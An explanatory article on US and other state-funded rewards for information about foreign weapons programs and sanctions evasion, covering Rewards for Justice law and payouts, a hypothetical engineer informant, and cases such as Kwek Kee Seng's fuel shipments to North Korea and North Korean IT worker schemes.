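# State-funded rewards for information on foreign weapons programs

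## What these rewards are and how they differ from other payments for secrets

A state-funded reward for information on a foreign weapons program is a benefit that one government promises to people who can tell it what another government is building, buying or hiding. It may be money, residence, protection from reprisal, or a combination. Intelligence services have long paid for such information in secret, but some governments also advertise for it. The best-known program that does so is the US State Department's Rewards for Justice, which pays for information on terrorism, certain foreign cyber activity and North Korean sanctions evasion. By its own count, it has paid over $250 million to more than 125 people since 1984 (The Jerusalem Post, *US offers reward of up to $20 million for information on Iran*).

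On 6 November 2026, eight months into a war between the United States and Iran, the program offered up to $20 million and possible relocation for information about Iran's nuclear program, according to Al-Monitor's *US offers $20 mn reward for info on 'Iran's nuclear program'* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Iran slams US's 'repugnant' USD 20 million reward for nuclear info* (2026) reports that within days Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, asked the United Nations and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites under agreements with its member states, to condemn the offer as "repugnant". The dispute is over whether such offers help states check on one another or are just espionage with a publicly advertised reward. It also matters for any agreement to limit AI development, which would likewise concern work done inside buildings that outsiders cannot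 enter.

### The terms of a public offer

A public reward offer is a state's published promise to pay anyone who supplies specified information, but the promise may not be legally binding. Under the U.S. Code's *Department of State rewards program*, the statute behind Rewards for Justice, the Secretary of State has sole discretion over payment, and no court may review the decision. Someone who supplies exactly the information requested therefore has no legal way to collect if the Secretary declines to pay.

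Almost anyone may claim a reward. The statute covers "any individual" except American or foreign officials who provide the information while performing their official duties. This exception bars a foreign police officer who forwards a file to an American counterpart, but probably not a state-employed weapons scientist who sends a tip at night against orders, because informing on an employer is not part of the job. Excluding such employees would make little sense in an offer aimed at a state program.

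The information eligible for a reward varies widely between offers. The November offer covers Iran's nuclear facilities, equipment and personnel, including scientists, and the movement of any of these. Other offers in 2026 were narrower. The National's *US widens reward offer for information on company aiding Iran's missile programme* (2026) reports that in July the program sought information about the financial dealings of employees of a company that aids Iran's missile program. A week later, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Offers $15 Million Reward for Information Leading to IRGC Drone Network* (2026), it offered up to $15 million for information leading to the disruption of the finances behind a drone maker linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. CBS News' *U.S. offers $10 million reward, chance to relocate for information* reports that in March the program asked for the whereabouts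 of ten senior Iranian leaders. An offer that identifies a particular foreign officer or operative in this way is a named bounty.

Informants are paid late. They know the maximum reward but can only guess at the other terms. Most offers tie payment to a result. The State Department's *Rewards for Justice* (2024) announcement on North Korean IT workers, for example, offered up to $5 million for information that leads to the disruption of the financial mechanisms supporting North Korea. The offer on Iran's nuclear program is even vaguer, and Al-Monitor noted that the State Department gave no specific parameters for what would earn $20 million.

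Protection is discretionary too. Rewards for Justice accepts tips through the messaging services Signal and Telegram and through Tor, a browser that hides a user's location. The Jerusalem Post reports that the program keeps its sources confidential and may relocate them and their families case by case. The statutory power to protect a recipient's identity is tied to payment of the reward, but the informant runs the greatest risk earlier, when sending the tip.

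### One engineer and the ways to tell

An invented case helps compare these rewards with other payments for secrets. An engineer installs casting equipment for solid-fuel rocket motors at a plant dug into a hillside. Her government has signed an agreement with a rival state that requires each side to limit its missile production and declare all its missile factories. This plant is not on her government's list. She knows where it is and roughly what it produces, and she has heard her managers discuss why they left it out.

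Suppose a rival state has published an offer for information on undeclared missile sites. An informant sends coordinates and a few photographs through Tor. Analysts she will never meet compare her message with what they already have, may ask her a question or two, and recommend either a sum or no payment. She has to provide everything asked of her before she is paid anything.

She might instead become a recruited agent, meaning an insider who works secretly for a foreign intelligence service on a continuing basis. An insider is anyone with first-hand access to a weapons program, a procurement network or an AI laboratory. An intelligence officer agrees terms with her in private and pays her at intervals for continued access to information, such as monthly output or the date a new production line opens. She has to stay in her job and behave normally. The difference between this arrangement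 and the public offer is less clear in practice, because an agency that receives a good tip from someone still inside the plant has good reason to ask that person to stay there.

If the engineer leaves the country and gives the rival her knowledge or some equipment, she is a defector, and in return she receives the right to live there, housing, an income and possibly a new name. The rival learns only what she knew when she left, and her former employers can infer from her absence which secrets to treat as lost. A public offer that includes relocation borrows from this arrangement, as does a law Congress passed in 1955, now the *Atomic Weapons and Special Nuclear Materials Information Rewards* chapter of the U.S. Code. That law provides up to $500,000 for an informant, and it allows a foreign informant and immediate family to settle permanently in the United States if the Secretary of State,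 the Attorney General and the intelligence director jointly find this to be in the public interest. The engineer could not use this law because it covers only nuclear material and atomic weapons that somebody illegally brings into, makes or acquires in, or exports from the United States, and its definition of an atomic weapon excludes a missile that can be separated from the warhead.

A whistleblower award is a payment to someone who reports a breach of law, often set as a share of the penalty collected. The Department of Justice's *Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program* pays for original and truthful information about corporate misconduct, in certain listed areas, that leads to a successful forfeiture. The department's 2024 guidance sets a minimum of $1 million in net forfeited proceeds, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* put the award at up to 30 percent of the first $100 million. Information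 about the hidden plant alone would earn the engineer nothing, because the plant is a government installation and no American prosecutor will make it forfeit anything. She would need to know about misconduct by a company in the plant's supply chain with assets that could be seized. If a machine-tool supplier broke American law to equip the plant, in a way that falls within the program's listed areas, and forfeited $40 million, she could receive up to $12 million.

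Rewards for a fugitive's arrest depend on information about a person. The Korea Daily's *U.S. Posts $15M Reward in North Korea Counterfeit Tobacco Scheme* describes one such offer, worth as much as $15 million in total, for tips that get any of seven North Koreans arrested or convicted. The United States accuses them of funding weapons of mass destruction through counterfeit tobacco. Ambassador Van Schaack explained in a VOA editorial that officials in a related State Department program for fugitives recommend payment only after a tip has helped to identify, find, capture or convict someone. The engineer could claim such a reward if prosecutors had charged the plant's director and she knew his travel plans, regardless of what she knew about the plant.

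An international organization could also pay for reports of a treaty breach, under rules the parties accepted, which would be a treaty-body reward. If the missile agreement had set up such a body, the engineer could send it the same photographs she would have sent to the rival.

| Channel | Are the terms public? | Must the conduct she discloses be unlawful? | Whose law does that conduct break? | Is the payer a party to the dispute? |
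|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public reward offer | Yes | No, the payer picks the subject | Possibly nobody's | Usually |
| Recruited agent's pay | No | No | Possibly nobody's | Usually |
| Defector's settlement | Rarely | No | Possibly nobody's | Usually |
| Whistleblower award | Yes | Yes | The payer's | Only as enforcer of its own law |
| Reward for an arrest | Yes | Yes | The prosecuting state's, or international criminal law | Often, as prosecutor |
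| Treaty-body reward | Yes | Yes | The treaty's | No |

A publicly advertised reward reaches people whom intelligence officers could not approach, including people the payer does not know exist. But the target country's security service also reads the advertisement, and can warn staff, watch for unusual phone use, or send in false tips.

Unlike a whistleblower award, the public offer does not require a breach of law. Without the missile agreement, the plant would be a lawful military secret of the kind every armed state keeps. A whistleblower program would not pay for information about it, but the rival's public offer could stay the same because it pays for information the rival wants.

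The engineer's safety also depends on whose law the plant breaks. A state that runs a whistleblower program is enforcing its own law, often on its own territory, where it can punish an employer who retaliates. The engineer's own government has probably made it a serious crime to disclose the plant, even if the plant violates the agreement. The rival has no police or courts in her city to protect her.

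The rival paying the reward has a stake in what it learns. It would not be equally content to learn that the hillside is empty, because it may want proof of cheating to leave the agreement, win a concession, or choose targets. Other governments know this and will discount what it announces, even when the engineer's photographs are genuine.

### Verification and what human sources add

Verification is the process by which parties to an agreement judge whether the others are complying. Usually each side declares what it has, and the others look for mismatches, partly through inspections, where the agreement allows them, and partly through national technical means, a state's own monitoring equipment, such as satellites. Deciding whether a mismatch is an error, an ambiguity or a violation is a political judgment as much as a technical one. Satellite images can show a new road, power line and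 pile of excavated rock at a hill, but not what is inside it. For example, EconoTimes' *Iran Asks U.N. and IAEA to Condemn U.S. Nuclear Reward Offer* (2026) carries a finding by the think tank CSIS that satellite imagery cannot confirm whether Pickaxe Mountain, near the Iranian nuclear site of Natanz, holds centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can fill such gaps only while they have access. The IAEA reported on 1 September 2026 that it could not establish the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's declared stock of enriched uranium, which it had last estimated in June 2025.

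An insider at a site can supply its location, which tells satellite operators where to look among thousands of hills. New images can then test the tip, so the two kinds of evidence are more useful together. The insider can also speak to intent. A factory that a clerk forgot to declare looks the same from orbit as one that a ministry decided to conceal, and only someone who sat in the meetings can tell which it is. Claims about intent are also the hardest to check. An image can confirm a tunnel entrance, but the only evidence of what managers said may be the word of an insider who hopes to be paid. Whether an inspection body could act on the tip would depend on its treaty's rules about human sources.

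### Two readings of a national bounty

A bounty offered by a single state can be seen as an aid to verification. The State Department argued along these lines when it presented the November offer, saying that because Iran had failed to comply with its IAEA obligations, the agency had lost its "continuity of knowledge" about the production and inventory of components such as centrifuges, meaning the unbroken record that lets inspectors say where everything is. The New Indian Express reports that Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan since the war of June 2025. On this view, when a state blocks inspections, paying people who know what is inside is a reasonable substitute, and the state has little ground for complaint because it could make the bounty pointless by letting the inspectors back in.

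The other reading is that the bounty is espionage, and that publishing it only means more people hear about it. *伊朗外长致信联合国要求谴责美国悬赏征集伊核情报* (刁 and 沙达提, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes a letter in which Araghchi argued that the offer encourages spying, turns nuclear scientists and technicians into targets, and violates the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. He added that a public bounty for information on facilities already under IAEA safeguards casts doubt on those safeguards, and he asked the agency's head to keep inspection data from being leaked or misused. The United States, which is offering the bounty, is also a belligerent. American and Israeli strikes hit Iranian nuclear sites again during the most intense phase of the 2026 war, and coordinates that could support a request for an inspection could equally be used for an air strike.

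## The legal authority, procedure and payout record of Rewards for Justice

### The 1955 law on smuggled atomic weapons

Nearly thirty years before Rewards for Justice began, the United States already offered money for information about atomic weapons, but only those that had reached its own territory or might do so. U.S. Congress' *Atomic Weapons Rewards Act of 1955* (1955) provided up to $500,000 for original information that led the government to an atomic weapon, plutonium or enriched uranium that someone had illegally brought into the country or made there. The act also covered attempts to do either, and post offices displayed its text in 1957.

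A board chaired by the Treasury Secretary ruled on claims. Its other members were the Secretary of Defense, the Attorney General, the Director of Central Intelligence and one member of the Atomic Energy Commission. The President had to approve any reward of $50,000 or more, and the Director of Central Intelligence then paid it out of intelligence funds. A 1965 reorganization gave the board's job to the Attorney General.

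Under the 1955 wording, someone who reported a completed act of smuggling could collect a reward only if the government then obtained the material. In August 1974 Congress dropped that condition and extended the law, which had dealt with bombs brought into the country, to conspiracies and illegal exports of American material. The Atomic Energy Commission had proposed the change, arguing in a letter preserved in the White House's *Omnibus Atomic Energy Bill* (1974) file that the amended law would help protect nuclear material and weapons from "diversion to unauthorized uses".

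The Justice Department's rules for handling claims, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Atomic Weapons and Special Nuclear Materials Rewards Regulations* (1982), were still in force in June 2026. Three assistant attorneys general, or their delegates, review each claim. They must consult the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Department of Energy, and they normally have 60 days to recommend a sum. The sum depends on how much material the government recovered or could recover, how dangerous the material was, and how good the information was and how hard it was to get. If the Attorney General refuses a claim, the claimant receives reasons, as far as national security allows. The statute behind Rewards for Justice sets no such deadline and gives informants no right to reasons.

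The 1955 law's offer of permanent residence is also generous, because under the U.S. Code it can extend to foreign informants who don't meet the ordinary requirements of immigration law.

It is unclear whether anyone has ever collected a reward under the law. The budget office's 1974 memorandum to the President and the Atomic Energy Commission's letter, written nineteen years after the law took effect, explain the amendments in some detail, but neither mentions a payment. This is weak evidence that no one was paid, because neither document had to list payments, and payments from intelligence funds could easily go unreported.

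### From terrorism to foreign governments

Congress created what is now Rewards for Justice in October 1984, in the Act to Combat International Terrorism. The State Department first called it the Counter-Terror Rewards Program, and soon shortened the name to HEROES. The same act separately authorized the Attorney General to pay rewards. The U.S. Code's *Protection of identity* section lets the Attorney General protect the identities of those recipients, much as the Secretary of State can for recipients of State Department rewards.

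The State Department's authority began with terrorism. Congress has amended it about twenty times since, and the U.S. Code now lists fifteen results that can earn a reward, from a drug trafficker's arrest to the recovery of assets that corrupt foreign officials stole. The changes that matter most for information about foreign states are these:

| Year | What Congress changed | Ordinary ceiling afterwards |
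|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Began rewards for information on terrorism | $500,000 |
| 1989 | Raised the ceiling | $2 million |
| 1994 | Counted certain help with acquiring nuclear weapons as terrorism | $2 million |
| 1998 | Raised the ceiling | $5 million |
| 2001 | Let the Secretary personally exceed the ceiling to combat terrorism | $5 million |
| 2004 | Added disruption of a terrorist organization's finances | $25 million |
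| 2017 | Added hacking directed by foreign governments, and the finances of people who breach North Korea sanctions | $25 million |
| 2021 | Added foreign election interference | $25 million |
| 2022 | Added hostage-taking, and required notice to Congress before a payment in cryptocurrency | $25 million |

The two additions of August 2017 let a program aimed at terrorists and criminals also pay for information on the work of foreign governments. The hacking provision rewards the identification or location of anyone who, under a foreign government's direction or control, aids or abets a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That act is the main American law against breaking into computers, and it also covers extortion threats in ransomware attacks, according to a VOA editorial. In July 2021 the State Department used the provision to offer up to $10 million for information on attacks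 against critical infrastructure. Congress had granted this power four years earlier, although Security Boulevard's *US Offers Bounty for Tips on State-Sponsored Cybercrime* (2021) credited the Biden administration with expanding the program. The offer on election interference also came from Congress, through the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021, according to the State Department announcement carried by HSToday.

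The North Korea provision is harder to recognize because it never names the country. It authorizes rewards for disrupting the "financial mechanisms" of anyone who has engaged in conduct described in "section 2914" of the same title of the Code. That number appears to be an error for section 9214, where the North Korea Sanctions and Policy Enhancement Act of 2016 lists the conduct that brings sanctions, including trade that helps the country build weapons of mass destruction. The program's offers on North Korea use the same phrase, which supports this reading.

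### Which weapons information qualifies

No paragraph in the statute authorizes rewards for information on foreign weapons programs in general. The closest provision is the definition of an "act of international terrorism", which includes any act that substantially contributes to the acquisition of a nuclear explosive device, or of certain nuclear material outside international safeguards, by an individual, a group or a "non-nuclear-weapon state". If such an act is against Americans or their property, information can earn a reward by leading to someone's arrest or conviction for the act, or by preventing, frustrating or favorably resolving it.

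This definition probably supplies the authority for the $20 million offer on Iran's nuclear program. The term "non-nuclear-weapon state" comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which counts as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The definition therefore covers Iran, and also North Korea, even though it has nuclear weapons. A tip about a new warhead plant in China or Russia would not qualify under this definition.

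Even for Iran, the offer matches the statute only loosely. The offer covers information about facilities, equipment and personnel, whereas the statute authorizes rewards for information that leads to a particular outcome. A technician could accurately describe a centrifuge hall without bringing about that outcome. The Secretary decides whether the description qualifies, and because no court can review the decision, nobody outside the government is likely to test how broadly the definition applies.

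The statute has no equivalent for chemical weapons, biological weapons or missiles. The Secretary may also treat any act that materially supports terrorism as terrorism. That might cover a shipment of rockets to an armed group, but it would be hard to apply to a state making missiles for its own army. This gap may explain why the 2026 rewards on Iran's missile and drone makers were offered for information about money instead of factories. The statute does allow rewards for disrupting a foreign terrorist organization's finances, and the United States has designated the Revolutionary Guards as one since 2019.

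The engineer who installed casting equipment for rocket motors could report the hidden plant's location, but that information does not obviously fit any of the fifteen grounds. If the Revolutionary Guards owned the plant, she might do better to name the bank that handled payment for the equipment. No ground covers the development of AI either. Congress would have to add one before the program could pay an insider for describing a foreign laboratory's training runs, unless the laboratory's staff were also doing something already on the list, such as helping their government break into computers.

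### From tip to payment

Informants can contact the program in person or remotely. A VOA editorial directs people to the security office at the nearest American embassy or to the program's accounts on messaging services, including WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram. In 2012 the U.S. State Department's *Rewards for Justice Program* page also listed the FBI, the American military, an email address, a telephone number that worked from some countries, and a postal address in Washington. The United States has no embassy in Tehran or Pyongyang, so an insider in Iran or North Korea has to rely on a phone or computer, or leave the country first.

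Informants mostly can't see what happens after they submit a tip. The statute leaves the method of checking tips to procedures that the Secretary of State develops in consultation with the Attorney General, partly so that rewards don't duplicate or interfere with the Justice Department's payments to its own informants. The State Department has said that an American investigating agency or an embassy usually nominates someone for a reward. An interagency committee chaired by the head of the department's Diplomatic Security Service then reviews the nomination and makes a recommendation to the Secretary. An informant therefore depends on an agency to take up the case, and the agency knows far better than the informant how much the tip contributed.

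Little public information exists on how officials set reward amounts. Ambassador Van Schaack told VOA that one factor in a related State Department program, for fugitives accused of war crimes, is the cost of keeping the informant and their family safe. If Rewards for Justice does the same, part of a large reward is meant to cover the cost of relocating.

The U.S. Code requires the Secretary to obtain the Attorney General's concurrence before making a reward in any matter over which there is federal criminal jurisdiction. Security Boulevard described the Secretary's discretion as subject only to consultation with the Attorney General. The concurrence requirement will cover most hacking cases, because the provision on hacking refers to an American crime. A tip about an enrichment hall inside Iran may involve no crime that American courts could try, in which case the Secretary needs nobody's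 agreement.

The Secretary of State must personally approve any reward above $100,000. The ordinary maximum is $25 million, but the Secretary can authorize up to $50 million for the capture of a terrorist organization's leader or for information leading to it. In other cases, the Secretary can exceed $25 million after determining that a larger sum is necessary to combat terrorism or defend the country against it. The $20 million offer on Iran's nuclear program is below the ordinary maximum. It would have been hard to fund before 2001, when Congress barred appropriations that would raise the program's unspent balance above $15 million.

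Since 2004 the Secretary has been able to give rewards as goods instead of money, and the statute gives a vehicle as an example. The Secretary can also pay in cryptocurrency after notifying the foreign affairs committees of both houses of Congress at least 15 days beforehand, but this provision gives the committees no power to stop the payment. Cryptocurrency would suit an informant whose bank reports to the government he has informed on, although his sudden wealth would still be conspicuous.

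Foreign informants have a weaker legal basis for relocation under the Rewards for Justice statute than under the 1955 law. The statute gives them no right of residence, so they have to rely on immigration law, which includes a visa category tied to eligibility for a reward.

Courts cannot review the Secretary's decisions about payment, a point for which Security Boulevard cites *Karr v. Kerry*, a 2014 case in the federal district court in Washington. There are defensible reasons for this. A lawsuit over an unpaid reward could force the government to reveal which tip led to a raid, and a program that receives thousands of messages from people hoping for a reward could spend years in court. But the informant bears the whole risk of a mistaken or unfair decision. Someone who would risk prison or execution for a payment of "up to" $20 million should probably discount that figure heavily.

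### When a foreign official can collect

The statute bars officials from receiving a reward if they supply the information as part of their job, regardless of how they learned it.

A customs officer whose ministry assigns her to share shipping records with the American embassy can't collect a reward for those records, even if they expose a smuggling network. If she then discovers that her ministry is holding some records back and sends them to the program from home, the rule's wording doesn't exclude her, even though she learned of both sets at work.

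An intelligence officer who poses as a disloyal technician on his superiors' orders is performing official duties, so he has no claim to a reward. This exclusion prevents payment only if the Americans find out who he is.

For federal employees and military personnel whose duties include investigating nuclear diversion, eligibility under the 1955 law depends instead on how they acquired the information. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, they can't collect rewards for what they learn during an investigation. The rules for that law don't bar foreign officials.

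Rewards for Justice can pay only an "individual", so an exile group that published the location of a secret site could not claim a reward, though one of its members might.

### What the program has paid

The program's latest public total is over $250 million paid to more than 125 people since 1984, an average of roughly $2 million each. Payments seem to have become more frequent. The program had rewarded just over 60 people by January 2013, according to congressional findings reproduced in the U.S. Code, so it has rewarded about as many people in the past fourteen years as in its first twenty-eight. These figures exclude the State Department's separate programs under the same statute, which offer rewards for information on drug traffickers and fugitives accused of war crimes.

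One payment accounts for about an eighth of the money. *Department of Justice Offering $10 Million Whistleblower Reward*, an article on the advocacy site Whistleblowers Blog, confuses the Justice Department with the State Department but reports that $30 million went to one person who disclosed the whereabouts of Saddam Hussein's sons, Uday and Qusay. It was the largest reward up to that point. American forces located the brothers with the help of such information and killed them in July 2003. The ordinary ceiling was then $5 million, so even if the payment counted as two rewards, it must have needed the Secretary's personal authorization. The average for the other recipients is about $1.8 million.

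The Hussein case is the closest public precedent for an offer aimed at a hostile state. The brothers belonged to a government that the United States had just overthrown, and the information led to a military assault instead of a trial. An Iranian official who reads an American request for the location of nuclear scientists could reasonably think of that case.

The other well-known case is the arrest of Ramzi Yousef, whom an American court later convicted of the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. The U.S. State Department credits the program with a significant role in the arrest. Neither the department's page nor the congressional findings give the size of the reward. Press accounts have usually put it at $2 million, the program's maximum when Pakistani and American agents caught Yousef in 1995. Congress also credited the program with information that led to the arrests or deaths of several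 members of Abu Sayyaf, a militant group in the Philippines that kidnapped and killed Americans and Filipinos.

The amounts the program offers are a poor guide to what it pays. The 2026 offers on Iran's nuclear program, the drone maker's finances and the ten senior leaders totaled at least $45 million, close to a fifth of everything the program has paid out in 42 years. An offer commits the government only to the cost of publicizing it. In 2008 Congress ordered the Secretary to authorize $50 million for the capture or death of Osama bin Laden, or for information leading to either. Congress removed that provision in January 2013, after American forces had killed him, and no payment for finding him is publicly known.

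No payment for information on a foreign weapons program, or on North Korea's finances, appears to be public. The successes that Congress listed in 2013 include none, but that list predates the North Korea provision by four years and doesn't cover later payments. Whistleblowers Blog reports that in most cases the government does not disclose that it has paid an award. The Secretary must report each payment to the foreign affairs committees within 30 days, including the amount, the recipient, the acts concerned and how much the information mattered, but may submit the report in classified form.

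On this evidence, the program may never have paid for a weapons tip, perhaps because nobody inside a weapons program has sent a good one. Or it may have paid several insiders, whose safety depends on nobody knowing. The roughly $220 million that did not go to the Hussein informant could include several such payments or none. Outsiders also cannot calculate a success rate, because they don't know how many tips the program received or how many were false. The statute does not expressly allow the program's annual report to Congress to be classified, but even that report would be of limited use. It must give total spending, including the cost of publicity, but does not have to break that total down by subject.

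## US rewards aimed at weapons procurement and North Korean sanctions evasion

Rewards for Justice rarely discloses its payments, but it has acknowledged two for information about North Korea's finances. In November 2022 the State Department said that the program had paid $5 million each to two people who helped disrupt an illicit financial scheme benefiting the country. That is the full amount the program usually advertises for information on North Korea. The department named neither the informants nor the scheme, so outsiders can't judge how much the tips contributed.

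The department also stated the program's total payments in that announcement, and The Jerusalem Post reported the same total four years later. Either the program has paid out very little since 2022 or it has stopped updating the figure.

### How a procurement network works

A procurement network buys goods for a weapons program while hiding who will use them. Suppose the casting equipment the engineer installed at the hidden rocket plant came from a foreign factory that could not legally sell it to her country. The plant, the end user, would have told a state purchasing agency what it needed. The agency would have hired a broker abroad to find a seller and arrange payment and delivery. The broker would have ordered the equipment through a front company, a registered business that exists mainly to hide the real customer. A shipping firm would have carried the crates to a harmless-looking address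 in a third country, where someone would have sent them on.

Payments may be easier to trace than shipments. A dollar transfer between two Asian companies usually passes through an American correspondent bank, which moves dollars on behalf of foreign banks. This gives American prosecutors a basis for bringing charges and sometimes money to seize.

A revenue network brings money into a sanctioned state. North Korea sells coal, cigarettes and the labor of its programmers, and its bankers abroad collect and launder the proceeds.

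Most participants see only part of the network. The engineer could read the manufacturer's name on the equipment, but she wouldn't know who bought it. A bank clerk sees payments between two unremarkable trading companies. A ship's captain knows where the cargo went but may not know who paid for it. The broker knows the most, because he has to match orders with payments and deliveries, and his bookkeeper may know nearly as much. But he is also the person prosecutors most want to charge, and a reward offer does not promise immunity. A bookkeeper or a former business partner may therefore be a likelier informant.

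These people usually live outside the sanctioned state, so informing is safer for them than for the engineer. They know about purchases and payments but can probably say little about the weapons themselves.

### Kwek Kee Seng and the Courageous

The case of Kwek Kee Seng, a Singaporean shipping agent, involved most of these roles. In 2019 he helped a group of Taiwanese clients sell gas oil, a commercial fuel, to North Korea in breach of UN sanctions. His supplier was Justin Low, an oil trader. According to *Singapore oil trader jailed for facilitating commercial fuel export to North Korea* (Wong, 2025), both men knew where the fuel was going.

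Singapore later brought charges involving about 12,260 metric tons of fuel delivered between September and November 2019, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Two Men And Three Companies Charged For Offences Relating To Illegal Export* (2023). The tanker Courageous transferred fuel to other ships at sea six times and made a final delivery at the North Korean port of Nampo.

Kwek ran his part of the operation remotely, passing the clients' instructions to the ships' captains and reviewing their loading reports. According to *2½ years’ jail for man wanted by FBI for facilitating oil supply* (Wong, 2026), shell companies run by the Taiwanese clients sent more than S$2.5 million to one of Kwek's companies, which passed all of it to Low and his firm for fuel. Another of Kwek's companies received nearly US$390,000, mostly for chartering ships, and he kept US$58,600 as his fee. The fuel was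 worth about US$6.9 million.

According to the US Justice Department's *United States Seizes Oil Tanker Used to Violate Sanctions Against North Korea*, the Courageous illicitly stopped transmitting its location for four months in 2019. Satellite images from that period show it transferring more than $1.5 million worth of oil to a sanctioned North Korean ship, the Saebyol, and traveling to Nampo. Kwek and his associates bought the tanker through front companies for over $500,000, and the dollar payments passed through American correspondent accounts.

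Cambodia seized the Courageous in March 2020. In April 2021, prosecutors in New York charged Kwek with conspiring to evade sanctions and launder money, and later that year a federal court ordered the ship's forfeiture. The US Justice Department's announcement of the charges, *U.S. Government Seizes Oil Tanker Used to Violate U.S. and U.N. Sanctions*, dates the Cambodian seizure to March 2021, but March 2020 is more likely because the American seizure warrant dates from April 2020.

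On either date, the government had the ship well before Rewards for Justice offered up to $5 million for information on Kwek in November 2022. The program already offered rewards for information on North Korean sanctions evasion in general, as Hotham's *U.S. offering million-dollar rewards for intel on North Korean sanctions-busting* reported when that offer began. According to The Asia Business Daily's *US Issues First International Wanted Notice for North Korea Sanctions Violator*, the Kwek reward was the program's first for information about a named person in connection with those sanctions.

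The State Department announced that Kwek "remains at large". Two days later, Singapore's police said he was in Singapore and they had held his passport since April 2021. Singapore Police Force's *Kwek Under Investigation In Singapore Since April 2021* (2022) adds that the police had told American law enforcement about their investigation two days after it began, and had written to ask for clarification of the announcement. "At large" may have meant only that Kwek was not in American custody. The reward offer could still have been useful, because it sought information that would disrupt a financial network. A tip about the Taiwanese clients or an unknown shell company might have qualified.

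Kwek pleaded guilty in Singapore, and in April 2026 a judge sentenced him to 30 months in prison and fined him S$80,000. The judge found that Kwek had been an important coordinator but not the mastermind. Low had received a sentence of just over a year in March 2025.

Kwek also admitted obstructing justice by giving his accomplices the phone he used to communicate with them, as he feared the FBI would obtain it. Wong reports that Kwek did this after the FBI placed a "bounty" on him in April 2021, but the American action that month was the criminal case, and the reward offer came eighteen months later. Even so, the incident shows that publicly naming a suspect can prompt him to hide evidence.

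No public evidence shows that the reward offer contributed to any of these results. Singapore opened its investigation in response to the American charges, and the Justice Department's account of the case relies on satellite images and payments. One of the two people who received $5 million could have reported the Courageous under the earlier general offer, but no public information connects them to the ship. The offer on Kwek was about 85 times the fee he kept, which was large enough to tempt someone in his position.

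When prosecutors announced the charges, the US Attorney in Manhattan correctly said that the Courageous was "out of service", but other ships continued the trade. Voice of America's *North Korea Ship-to-Ship Transfers* describes a North Korean ship that switched off its tracking signal in October 2025 and apparently met two tankers in the East China Sea to take on oil. One of them, the Hui Xin, supplied another North Korean tanker that December. Rewards for Justice is offering up to $5 million for information on this trade. Surveillance had already identified the Hui Xin, so an informant would be most useful for explaining who hired it and how they paid.

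### North Korea's programmers and bankers

North Korea also earns money by placing its programmers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. An accomplice may keep the employers' laptops running at a house in the United States, which investigators call a laptop farm, so that the workers appear to be in the country. The workers send their pay home through online payment services, Chinese bank accounts or cryptocurrency.

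Rewards for Justice has made at least two offers on these schemes, each worth up to $5 million. The US State Department (2024) announced the first in May 2024, for information on three workers who used the names Jiho Han, Chunji Jin and Haoran Xu, and on their manager, Zhonghua. The second, in December 2024, covered two North Korean-controlled companies, Yanbian Silverstar in China and Volasys Silverstar in Russia. Radio Free Asia's *US offers $5 million bounty for information on North Korean IT firms* (2024) reports that about 130 of their workers got jobs at American companies and nonprofits between 2017 and 2023, and generated at least $88 million. That is roughly $113,000 per worker per year, if all worked throughout. According to the US Justice Department, which indicted 14 people over the scheme, superiors ordered some of the workers to earn at least $10,000 a month.

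The government already knew a lot about the Silverstar companies when it made the offer. It had sanctioned both in 2018, and the trade newsletter WTTL reports that federal agents later seized 12 web domains that their workers used to disguise themselves. The State Department also knew the name of their chief executive, Jong Song Hwa. An informant would have needed to give more specific information, such as where the companies kept their money. No payment or seizure resulting from the offer appears to be public.

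Even closing both companies would have reduced North Korea's income only slightly. The US Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* puts revenue from all North Korean IT worker schemes at nearly $800 million in 2024. The Silverstar companies had averaged about $15 million a year, less than 2 percent of that.

In July 2025, the State Department offered $15 million in rewards for seven North Koreans through its Transnational Organized Crime Rewards Program, which is separate from Rewards for Justice. The largest reward, up to $7 million, was for Sim Hyon-sop, whom prosecutors accuse of leading a tobacco-smuggling operation to earn dollars for North Korea, as CyberScoop reported. Sim represented North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank, according to the US Justice Department's wanted poster, *Sim Hyon-Sop*. The program had previously offered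 $5 million for him and, as VOA reported, up to $500,000 each for others.

The United States offered up to $3 million for information on Kim Se Un, another of the seven. The US Treasury Department describes him as a representative of Sobaeksu, a sanctioned North Korean company, and says he ran a company from Vietnam and hired more programmers to work outside North Korea.

A bookkeeper who knows which account receives the programmers' wages could help Rewards for Justice disrupt a network. A hotel employee who recognizes Sim might be more useful to the organized crime program, whose rewards require an arrest or conviction. Police in the country where Sim is staying would still have to arrest him, and he can avoid most of that risk by returning to Pyongyang.

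| Offer announced | Subject | Program | Maximum | Result required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | Li Fangwei, accused of supplying Iran's missile program | Organized crime | $5 million | Arrest or conviction |
| November 2022 | Kwek Kee Seng | Rewards for Justice | $5 million | Financial disruption |
| May 2024 | Three North Korean IT workers and their manager | Rewards for Justice | $5 million | Financial disruption |
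| December 2024 | Yanbian Silverstar and Volasys Silverstar | Rewards for Justice | $5 million | Financial disruption |
| March 2025 | Liu Baoxia and three associates, accused of supplying Iran | Rewards for Justice | $15 million | Financial disruption |
| July 2025 | Sim Hyon-sop and six others | Organized crime | $15 million in total | Arrest or conviction |
| July 2026 | Kimia Part Sivan, an Iranian drone maker | Rewards for Justice | $15 million | Financial disruption |

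No arrest of Sim or Kim Se Un appears to have been made public. American authorities have had more success against people who help the programmers from inside the United States. The US Justice Department's *Justice Department Announces Nationwide Actions to Combat Illicit North Korean Government Revenue* reports guilty pleas from four Americans and a Ukrainian who supplied identities. In another case, the department announced prison sentences for two Americans who ran laptop farms, including nine years for Kejia Wang. Their scheme used the stolen identities of at least 80 people, affected more than 100 companies and earned North Korea over $5 million. The department did not credit a reward in either announcement.

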